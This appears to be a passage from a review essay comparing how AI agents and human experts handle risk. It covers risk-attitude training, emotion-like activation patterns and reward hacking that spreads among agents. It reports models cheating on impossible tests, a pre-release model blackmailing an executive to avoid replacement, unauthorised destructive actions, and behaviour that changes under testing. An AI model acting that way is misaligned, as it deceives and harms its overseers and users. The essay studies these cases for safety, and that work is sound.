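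*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability in poker. GPT-5.4 voluntarily played about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models played between 18% and 23%, and these differences persisted when the models played one another. Most models became more cautious when they were short of chips, which fits the theory of Jarne Ornia and colleagues if many rounds remain. This result doesn't show that an agent would be cautious on its last attempt.

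### Training a risk attitude

Developers can change a model's risk attitude directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risk-seeking choices. When the researchers asked the models how they tended to choose between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

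A model's description of its own risk-taking does not always match its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied four small open models by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They built some patterns from descriptions of risk-taking people and others from the model's own choices in two gambling games. The patterns built from descriptions changed answers to risk and personality questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but changed play in the games in none of 40. The patterns built from the model's choices changed play in all 16 tests and had little effect on questionnaire answers. By combining the two kinds, they could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more.

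This is consistent with Betley's result. Training on choices can change both how an agent chooses and how it describes itself, even if a researcher can later make the two diverge. Because they can diverge, asking an agent how careful it is cannot replace testing what it does.

Ordinary post-training also affects models' risk attitudes unintentionally. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more cautious with investments. Telling them to adopt a different risk attitude did not fully reverse this. Training in mathematical reasoning makes models closer to risk-neutral. These two effects may explain why some recent models are nearly risk-neutral and Opus 5 is not, though Mikaelson and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

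Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, set out to instil a precise amount of risk aversion. They wanted an agent that gains less and less from each extra dollar, according to this formula:

usefulness of x dollars = −e^(−0.01x)

Such an agent values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 instead. It still chooses a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The purpose is to make a badly aligned AI prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing much more.

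The researchers wrote this attitude into a description of the model's character and put it in the prompt of one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, which did not see the description, to respond as the first would. The training situations were open-ended and never presented a menu of options with numerical odds, but the trained models still became more risk-averse on such menus. On two Qwen models, the best versions also chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases across four altered formats, one of which required the model to act through a tool. Models trained on worked answers to the menus did so in 46% to 57% of cases. On two Gemma models, however, training on worked answers did as well or better.

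How far the attitude spreads matters more for safety than how well it fits the formula. In the Gemma models, it carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved and other people's money. An agent could be careful with its own resources and less careful with other people's, which is the opposite of what an employer wants. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious in close decisions, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. An earlier experiment that Dhoot and colleagues build on found that caution learned at low stakes carried over only partly to enormous ones.

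Another approach, described in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trains a single model that takes a risk level as an input, so an operator can choose how much weight it gives to bad outcomes each time it runs. No one can adjust a mountain guide's tolerance for risk in this way, though someone still has to pick the right level for the model's task.

### Models at the slot machine

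Models come closest to human thrill-seeking when they keep gambling despite losses. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models, giving each $100 and a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the bet. Every bet lost 10% on average, so the best decision was not to play. With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% to 72%, depending on the model.

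Larger bets don't fully explain the difference. In a second experiment with three of the models, one group of games required the maximum bet every round and another allowed any bet up to the same maximum. The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though they could bet less. Lee and colleagues then tested the freedoms one at a time in Llama 3.1 8B.

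| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed bet of $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model chooses again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses every round, up to its whole starting balance of $100 | 80% |

With a fixed bet, Llama usually stopped after its first loss, and in many games it never bet. When it could choose its bet, it played about 16 rounds. The trouble comes from the decision after a loss, where the patients in the investment game also differed most from healthy players.

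In another game, where every investment lost money on average, inviting models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Models often raised the target as they played, so it did not serve as a stopping point. Instructing them to maximise the final balance made almost no difference in that game.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and do not claim that the models crave anything. The behaviour may have more ordinary explanations. The models may not have worked out that every bet was a bad one, and telling them to maximise expected value did reduce the effect of free betting. They may also have been role-playing a gambler. To test for imitation, the researchers added an example game in which the player kept raising the bets, and this increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. That test addresses copying from the prompt,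 but it can't rule out habits picked up in pretraining from stories about gamblers, and some prompts contained cues from gambling research, such as a mention of hidden patterns.

Even in people, thrill-seeking is only weakly linked to gambling. The newest models, which mostly choose the option with the higher average payoff, might well refuse to play if they knew the odds. But agents seldom know the odds. An agent that can choose a new, more drastic fix after each failed attempt is in much the same position as Llama when it could choose its own bets. This comparison seems a more useful warning than the word "addiction".

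### Experts and models in the same wargame

Few of these comparisons involve experts. The clearest exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which used a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 human players had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research, and played in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulated similar teams in separate games. The players first advised the US president on how to respond to Chinese vessels, and then on what to do after a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

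GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first stage, all three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

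The models' simulated discussions also failed to reproduce the disagreement found among experts, and changing the players from pacifists to aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Real teams may be careful partly because some members object.

The experiment no longer shows what current models can do, and its results never reflected caution alone. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate human players, so a mismatch could just as easily come from a poor picture of experts as from a different attitude to risk. The experts faced no danger, and we don't know whether they would choose the same way in a real crisis. The designers also gave the game no single best course of action, so how closely a model matched the experts doesn't measure its safety.

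In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In Payne's maritime crisis, by contrast, the models hardly ever chose to escalate. The nuclear games lasted longer and set models against one another, so part of the difference may come from how each responded to the other's threats. No experts played the same nuclear crisis, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful.

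### From stated odds to real tools

Most of these experiments tell the model that it faces a gamble and list the outcomes, whereas an agent working on a server has to notice the gamble for itself. Ge and colleagues came slightly closer to the agent's situation by replacing stated odds with a record of past results. Every leading model's choices then moved further from the best average payoff, dramatically for the conversational models and mostly slightly for the reasoning models. New models look so consistent because they do the arithmetic, and that depends partly on being given the numbers.

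The probabilities are also unrealistic. Mikaelson and colleagues used even odds throughout, whereas a shortcut that worries an agent's owner might go wrong once in a thousand times and cause enormous damage. They warn that answers to lotteries may not predict whether a model will cheat on a task or break safety rules, and they plan to test this. The tool test by Dhoot and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to real work, but it changed how the model gave its answer and left the decision much the same.

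When a scenario stated that a bad outcome would have a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, cautious models stayed cautious however Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the question. When the bad outcome was only a lower number, the models' caution varied with the wording. A permission check on a server usually returns only a denial, so the agent has to work out whose data the check protects. Developers could try adding the consequence of bypassing the check to that message.

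## Whether language models act as if they had something to lose

An AI agent has no personal stake in its work. It could still act as if it did, because it learned from the writing of people who feared for their lives, jobs and savings. Researchers have looked for this behaviour by examining models' internal activity and by telling models that they stand to lose something.

### Finding the emotion patterns

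The most detailed study of the internal activity comes from a team at Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion. Then they fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The pattern for an emotion is a difference between averages:

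pattern for "desperate" = average activity in "desperate" stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed the main ways the activity varies in emotionally neutral text, so that the patterns would reflect fewer irrelevant differences between stories.

A pattern found in this way might reflect vocabulary more than emotion. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model versions of a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

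*World Properties without World Models* (2026) casts doubt on some of the other evidence. It describes a test with simple word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in a story, even when the writer was told not to name it. Telling sad stories from angry ones is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions in any deeper sense. But the word-vector test doesn't apply to the Tylenol result, where the wording barely changes, or to experiments in which researchers steer the model with emotion patterns.

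In one such experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the "blissful" change and 15% after the "hostile" one.

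### Desperation and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, covers two situations that matter more for caution. In one, the model was given coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It subsided once the trick had worked. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

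In the other situation, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive responsible. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also raised the rate, which Anthropic interprets as removing the model's hesitation. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but at high levels the model revealed the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

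The desperation did not always show in what the model wrote. When the model had less of the "calm" pattern, its cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. When it had more of the "desperate" pattern, it cheated just as much, but its written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A supervisor who checks an agent's reasoning for signs of panic could therefore miss the state most likely to lead to a shortcut.

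Anthropic later saw similar activity in Mythos Preview. In one session, a fault stopped the model's command tool from returning any output, and the model tried 847 times to get a result. The "frustrated" pattern peaked early, while the "desperate" pattern built up gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, one of which it labelled a "desperate hack" in its own code. The session shows that the pattern can arise in ordinary technical work, without any threat to the model. Because nobody steered the model, the session doesn't establish that the pattern caused the persistence.

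Sofroniew and colleagues say that these "functional emotions" do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, so when Claude writes a story they represent the character's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's afterwards. The model can still use earlier text to recover the emotional context. By contrast, a frightened climber's heart keeps racing whatever the climber is talking about.

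Another weakness is that this is a single study. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which describes an attempt to repeat the first steps in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, notes that Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model and that Anthropic released no code. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different steering method and also found that emotions change how agents act over many steps. They found that some emotions improved both capability and safety, but strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect.

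### Points against pain

A more direct test is to offer a model a stake and see what it will give up to protect that stake. Biologists do this with animals, for example by measuring how much cold an animal will tolerate to reach better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the idea for nine language models. They asked each model to choose 1, 2 or 3, told it that it would receive that many points, and instructed it to get as many as it could. They said choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", which they either rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times. When they left out the pain, all nine models chose 3 every time.

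When pain was rated on a numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points if the pain was low and gave them up once it passed a certain level. Each extra unit of pain cut the odds of taking the points by about 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. When the pain was described in words, Llama 3.1 405B took the points however bad it was.

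None of these models had reason to expect a real injury. Keeling and colleagues suggest only that some models have a detailed representation of how strongly pain motivates people, and they don't present the results as a test of whether models can feel. It is unclear whether this representation motivates the models themselves or whether they use it to work out what a person would do.

Some of the answers look like reactions to particular words. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in over three quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense", but in fewer than a tenth when it was "excruciating". *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) found a similar ambiguity inside Gemma 2 9B, which avoided nearly all pain at any intensity. Steering the model along the direction that separates pain from pleasure shifted its preference between options 2 and 3, so that direction can affect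 the choice. But a simple count of the words in the prompt also carried much of the information about pain and pleasure found in the model.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain with losses that could happen to an AI system, such as deletion, shutdown, reduced computing power and closer human oversight. They also offered free time as a reward. They tested eight models on six kinds of stake, varying each from 0 to 10. In 26 of the 48 combinations of model and stake, the size of the stake made no meaningful difference. In only five did the model's choices change in a large and orderly way as the stake grew.

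Deletion had the clearest effects. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at the slightest risk of deletion but was nearly indifferent to everything else, including shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking the points until the deletion level was almost halfway up the scale. People who fear death usually dislike similar things too, so Opus 4.1's near-indifference to shutdown is odd. The model's behavior looks more like a specific reaction to the topic of deletion than a general wish to survive.

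A model could also avoid deletion simply because a deleted player can't earn points in later rounds. The agents that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe protect their budgets for the same reason. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that it was the final round, when a player trying only to maximize points should no longer have a reason to avoid deletion. The models' responses did not consistently fit this explanation, though the test was small, with 10 runs at each level.

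### Injecting pain instead of describing it

If a model had something that worked like pain, we would expect more of it to make the model protect itself. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain. The study compared the activity that painful situations produce in 25 open models with the activity for fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other controls, and took the difference as a "pain direction". It then steered versions of Qwen 2.5 along this direction and let them choose between two buttons. Extra training had stopped these versions from automatically denying that they have feelings.

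These models chose the harmful button in at most 5% of trials without steering and in 51% to 94% with the pain direction added, depending on the model and the button. The harmful buttons would supposedly delete the user's photographs, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Steered models chose them even when the button offered nothing in return, and steering left the largest model's accuracy on factual questions unchanged. Choosing to delete itself for no benefit does not look like self-protection, unlike lashing out or trying to make the pain stop, which a creature in pain might do. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain direction mostly disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm.

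Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) repeated part of this without the extra training. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction applied and 29% with a sadness direction of the same strength. When Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed, it did not mention pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly from the model's activity.

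After training on some examples, the 32B model correctly reported the injected state on new tasks, so its earlier silence was not due to a limit on what it could express. Without that training, a model can be in a state that makes it much more destructive and still report that nothing is different. A tired guide may also not notice being tired, but colleagues on the same rope can usually see it.

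### Crossing poisoned ground

The points-and-pain game takes a single move. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a simulation that ran over many steps. Each agent moved around a grid, used energy with every step and died when its energy ran out. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agent to stay alive.

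In one experiment, an agent had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in half the trials and crossed a poison zone in the rest, where the instructions included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

| Model | Followed the instruction, safe route | Followed the instruction, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
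| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the falls as a survival instinct overriding the task. A simpler possibility is that the agents judged the task impossible. The models that went ahead advanced about 7 steps on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way would have had good reason to stop even if it placed no value on its life. A version in which the agent dies just after delivering the treasure would separate the two explanations.

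The experiment also seems to have used only six trials per condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. A fall from six out of six to two out of six is suggestive for one model and more convincing when three models show it. The three models that always went ahead were among the more capable ones, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that self-protection grows with capability.

In another experiment, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour to take its energy in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its own energy in 83%. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They suggest that GPT-4o had taken the threat seriously before. But the agent's situation had not changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half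 of trials with or without the sentence. Because one sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much, that behaviour is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do on a company's servers.

### Threats and tips

Some users try to give a model a stake by threatening it or promising it money. If this worked reliably, it would be evidence that models treat such stakes as real. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong associations between threats and changes in the performance of three models, but its design could not establish that the threats caused them.

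A group at the Wharton School has tested claims like this more systematically. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes made them worse, and that the effect was hard to predict. A later report in the same series found that threats and tips generally made no significant difference to benchmark scores. People usually work harder for a bonus, within limits, so the analogy with a human expert seems to fail here.

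These tests measure accuracy, but a stake could affect caution without affecting accuracy. A surgeon who fears a lawsuit may order more diagnostic tests without knowing any more medicine. A better test here would be to offer the agent a tip for finishing a job and count how often it bypasses a permission check.

### Imitation, training or test cues

One explanation for all this is that the model is imitating a human character. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about what a character feels shape the performance. The emotion patterns support this explanation, since they come largely from pretraining and apply to whichever character is speaking. Masumori and Ikegami also trace their agents' behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If imitation is the main cause, findings about frightened people should apply to models to some extent. But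 which findings apply would depend on the kind of person the situation suggests, and that person would differ between a scene about a ruthless office rivalry and one about a conscientious engineer.

Post-training could also have given models preferences of their own. Keeling and colleagues think training for harmlessness explains why some models avoided even mild pain, and training for helpfulness explains why some would not give up points for pleasure. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview fit this view in part. Anthropic asked the model to choose between small services to others and changes it had earlier suggested that would benefit itself. Mythos Preview chose its own benefit over saving a user a few hours' work 83% of the time, but over sparing someone a minor harm only 12% of the time.

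Anthropic had not directly trained Mythos Preview to want these benefits, so its desire for them may be a side effect of other training. This desire is at most a weak survival drive. Given a choice between avoiding the end of the current conversation and being slightly helpful, five Claude models preferred to avoid the ending only 27% of the time on average.

The remaining possibility is that models respond to cues in the test, such as the sentence about a game. Mythos Preview, for example, chose its own benefit over minor helpfulness in 59% of cases when the question was neutral, and in 83% when it came from Anthropic's "model welfare team". A model that infers from the wording what the experimenters are interested in may produce more of it. The pain game is especially susceptible to this, because a threat of pain has no obvious purpose in a game about points except to test whether the player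 will avoid it.

Test cues probably explain much of the evidence from single questions and simulated worlds, where changing the wording often matters more than changing the stake. They explain the steering results less well, because researchers change the model's internal activity while the scenario stays the same. They explain the session with the broken tool even less well, because it contained no threat and no hint of a psychological test.

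Imitation seems to best explain where the patterns come from, while post-training affects when they become active and how strongly. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, post-training strengthened "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". An agent may therefore act as if it had something to lose, but what it seems to fear losing can change between prompts. A guide's fear of falling is much steadier because describing the drop differently doesn't change it.

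### When something like fear helps

The effect of fear depends on what the decision-maker is afraid of. Suppose an agent at a permission check can either ask its user or try a workaround, and that a single number stands for how much it fears some outcome:

appeal of an action = benefit − fear × chance of the feared outcome

More fear can increase or reduce caution, depending on the feared outcome. The workaround might have a 10% chance of damaging someone's data, while asking has none, so more fear of damage makes asking more attractive. But if asking has a 60% chance of failing the job and the workaround only 20%, more fear of failure makes the workaround more attractive. Fear can also have opposite effects in people, who may stay off an icy road or brake in panic once they are on it.

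Anthropic has found what looks like this reversal in its own models. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards calm made it less likely to cheat or blackmail. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the company took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database, and had the model continue from just before the destructive step. Steering it towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage, while steering it towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects.

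Anthropic calls the effect somewhat unexpected, and suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once while negative ones push it to stop and think. The situations also differed greatly. Desperation was a reason to act in the blackmail and coding tests, where the model faced replacement or certain failure unless it did something drastic. In the coding sessions, the danger came from moving quickly past a warning, so unease was a reason to stop. Nervousness seems to have restrained Sonnet 4.5 too, since weakening it increased blackmail. "Fear" may therefore be too broad a word for these patterns, because a nervous agent and a desperate one can behave very differently.

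The strength of an internal feature also matters. Mythos Preview has one that responds to unsafe and risky code. In a session where the model was searching for passwords it was not authorized to use, strengthening this feature made it stop and refuse. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the forbidden action more likely, and only a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic's explanation is that a moderate increase brings the action to mind, and a larger one adds the sense that it is wrong.

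Such a signal may not be enough at its natural strength to prevent reckless actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions even when its internal activity indicates that it is aware they are transgressive. The patients who kept drawing from decks they could identify as losing had a similar gap between knowing and acting, though the causes are surely different.

In its account of the Sonnet 4.5 work, Anthropic suggests that strengthening the "calm" pattern could make models less likely to write code that cheats. The later results suggest that the same change might make an agent quicker to delete a colleague's files. A developer adjusting an agent's mood would therefore have to test the change both on jobs the agent cannot finish honestly and on routine jobs where the main hazard is haste. Training the agent to sound calm would be worse because, as Anthropic warns,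 it could teach the model to hide the pattern without removing it.

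## Reputation, blame and learning from others

A guide who takes foolish risks can lose clients, face a lawsuit or earn the contempt of other guides, even if nobody dies. This social pressure makes many experts more careful, but it can also make them timid or lead them to gamble or hide mistakes. An AI agent has no career or money to lose, so most of these consequences fall on somebody else. Agents do, however, copy one another.

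### Protecting a reputation

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, gives the standard economic model of career concerns. At the start, neither the worker nor the employers know how able the worker is. Employers see only results:

result = ability + effort + luck

Nobody pays a bonus for a good result. But a good result raises the employers' estimate of the worker's ability, and future pay depends on that estimate:

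new estimate = old estimate + weight × (result − expected result)

Employers give a new result more weight when they know little about the worker, and less when luck matters a great deal. If ability and luck vary equally at the start, the first result has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the tenth 1/11. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics without changing the qualitative results. The model implies that reputation motivates a guide with a long record less than a newcomer, though a single death could still end either career.

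Concern for reputation can lead experts to take too little risk or too much. Suppose clients rate a guide's skill at 50 and pay in proportion to the rating. A hard climb will raise the rating to 60 or lower it to 40 with equal probability. The average is still 50, so a guide who dislikes uncertain income will refuse the climb, even if the risk is worth taking for the client. Now suppose an employer guarantees that the guide's pay will never fall. The guide will then earn either 60 or 50 after the climb, so a selfish guide will accept it even if it is a bad risk for the client. A guide who will lose the job unless the rating reaches 60 also has a reason to gamble.

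### Who pays when an agent fails

| What can happen to an expert | Nearest counterpart for an AI agent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results lower future pay | Low scores in training change the model's weights | The developer, which pays for the training |
| Clients go elsewhere | Customers leave the developer | The developer |
| An employer dismisses the expert | The developer withdraws the model | The developer, and users who have to switch |
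| A victim sues | A victim sues the developer or the company using the agent | Whoever the court holds liable, and the victim for any loss not recovered |
| Good behaviour lapses when nobody is watching | The model behaves better when it seems to be tested | Users and others who relied on the tests |

Training is the closest of these to a career, but a guide chooses to be careful in order to stay employed, while training changes the model itself. A model can therefore end up with careful habits without any concern for its reputation. It can also end up with habits that only look careful to the grader.

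The developer has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to train its models to be cautious. But customers see an agent's unnecessary questions every day and may never see the one job in a thousand that goes badly wrong. A developer that cares mainly about what customers notice could therefore make its agents too bold, especially if the victims of a failure are not customers.

Threatening an AI agent with replacement seems a poor substitute for a guide's fear of dismissal. In the tests described earlier, most models gave up little to avoid a shutdown, but an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail when about to be replaced. An agent that did care about replacement might behave like the guide who needs a rating of 60.

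Workers in Holmstrom's model make an effort only because employers see the results. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested kept or broke its promise depending mostly on what it thought the grader rewarded. A guide may also take less care when no one is watching, but clients on the rope see most of what the guide does, while an agent may do thousands of jobs that no person reads about.

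### Liability and people who cannot pay

The law can make a decision-maker pay for harm, but only up to what that person owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people with few assets therefore take too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because the court can't collect the rest. This is a legal version of the capped losses that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe.

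Suppose a $500 precaution would reduce the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a purely selfish person with only $30,000 in assets wouldn't buy it, because it would save them only $300 in expected payments. In Shavell's model, people whose assets are low enough take no care and engage in too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

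The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they failed to take proper care. With the same numbers, buying the precaution removes the whole expected payment of $600 (2% of $30,000), so even a selfish person would spend the $500 it costs. Developers could copy this rule in training by giving an agent credit for making the required checks, as well as penalising accidents. This would work only if the grader could distinguish real checks from token ones.

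Shavell also considers requiring people to buy liability insurance. If insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly, fully insured people take the right amount of care. If insurers can't see this, fully insured people in the model take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets may undesirably keep some of them out of an activity.

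An AI agent owns nothing, so the most relevant of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to others who have assets and can control whoever causes the harm, as the law does with employers. The developer controls how the agent is trained, and the company using it controls its tools and permissions. A disaster could cost more than either could pay, which would put them in the electricity company's position. Insurers might be able to monitor an agent better than they can monitor a guide, because software can record every command, but a log of commands doesn't always show why the agent acted.

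Shavell's model assumes that decision-makers weigh only their own losses, so it doesn't imply that an agent with no assets that was trained to avoid harming others will take no care.

Liability can also lead experts to take too many visible precautions. In 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, which means ordering tests or avoiding patients mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Doctors who resent lawsuits may exaggerate in a survey, but Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found more direct evidence in 2019. They studied US military hospitals, where serving personnel could not sue but other patients could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

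Patients and insurers pay for the extra tests, and users would bear the burden of similar caution in an agent. A developer that penalises visible harm but not needless refusals may get an agent that constantly asks for permission. Users may then approve every request without reading it, so the requests no longer protect anyone.

### A cheat in the shared record

Experts also learn how much care is normal by watching colleagues. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete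 the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for two other models.

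| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, far more than the 7% when it worked alone. The likely cause is one sentence in the instructions for teams, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The rules banned cheating but the system accepted only cheats, so some agents may have treated the rule as unimportant. People face the same conflict when a workplace rewards results that its own rules make impossible.

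An accepted cheat could spread because other agents take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated, which is consistent with the second explanation because a rejected cheat still contains working code.

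Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Learning from human text therefore doesn't inevitably lead a model to copy cheats. The difference between models may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

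People copy rule-breaking too. In 2008, Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg partly blocked the entrance to a car park in the Dutch city of Groningen with a fence. Signs told people not to go through the gap and not to lock bicycles to the fence. The share of people who went through the gap was 27% when four bicycles stood nearby and 82% when the bicycles were locked to the fence, about a twelvefold rise in the odds. Vaid's pooled estimate for agents is a 119-fold rise in the odds, or 63-fold by another method. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the agents' response looks at least as strong as people's.

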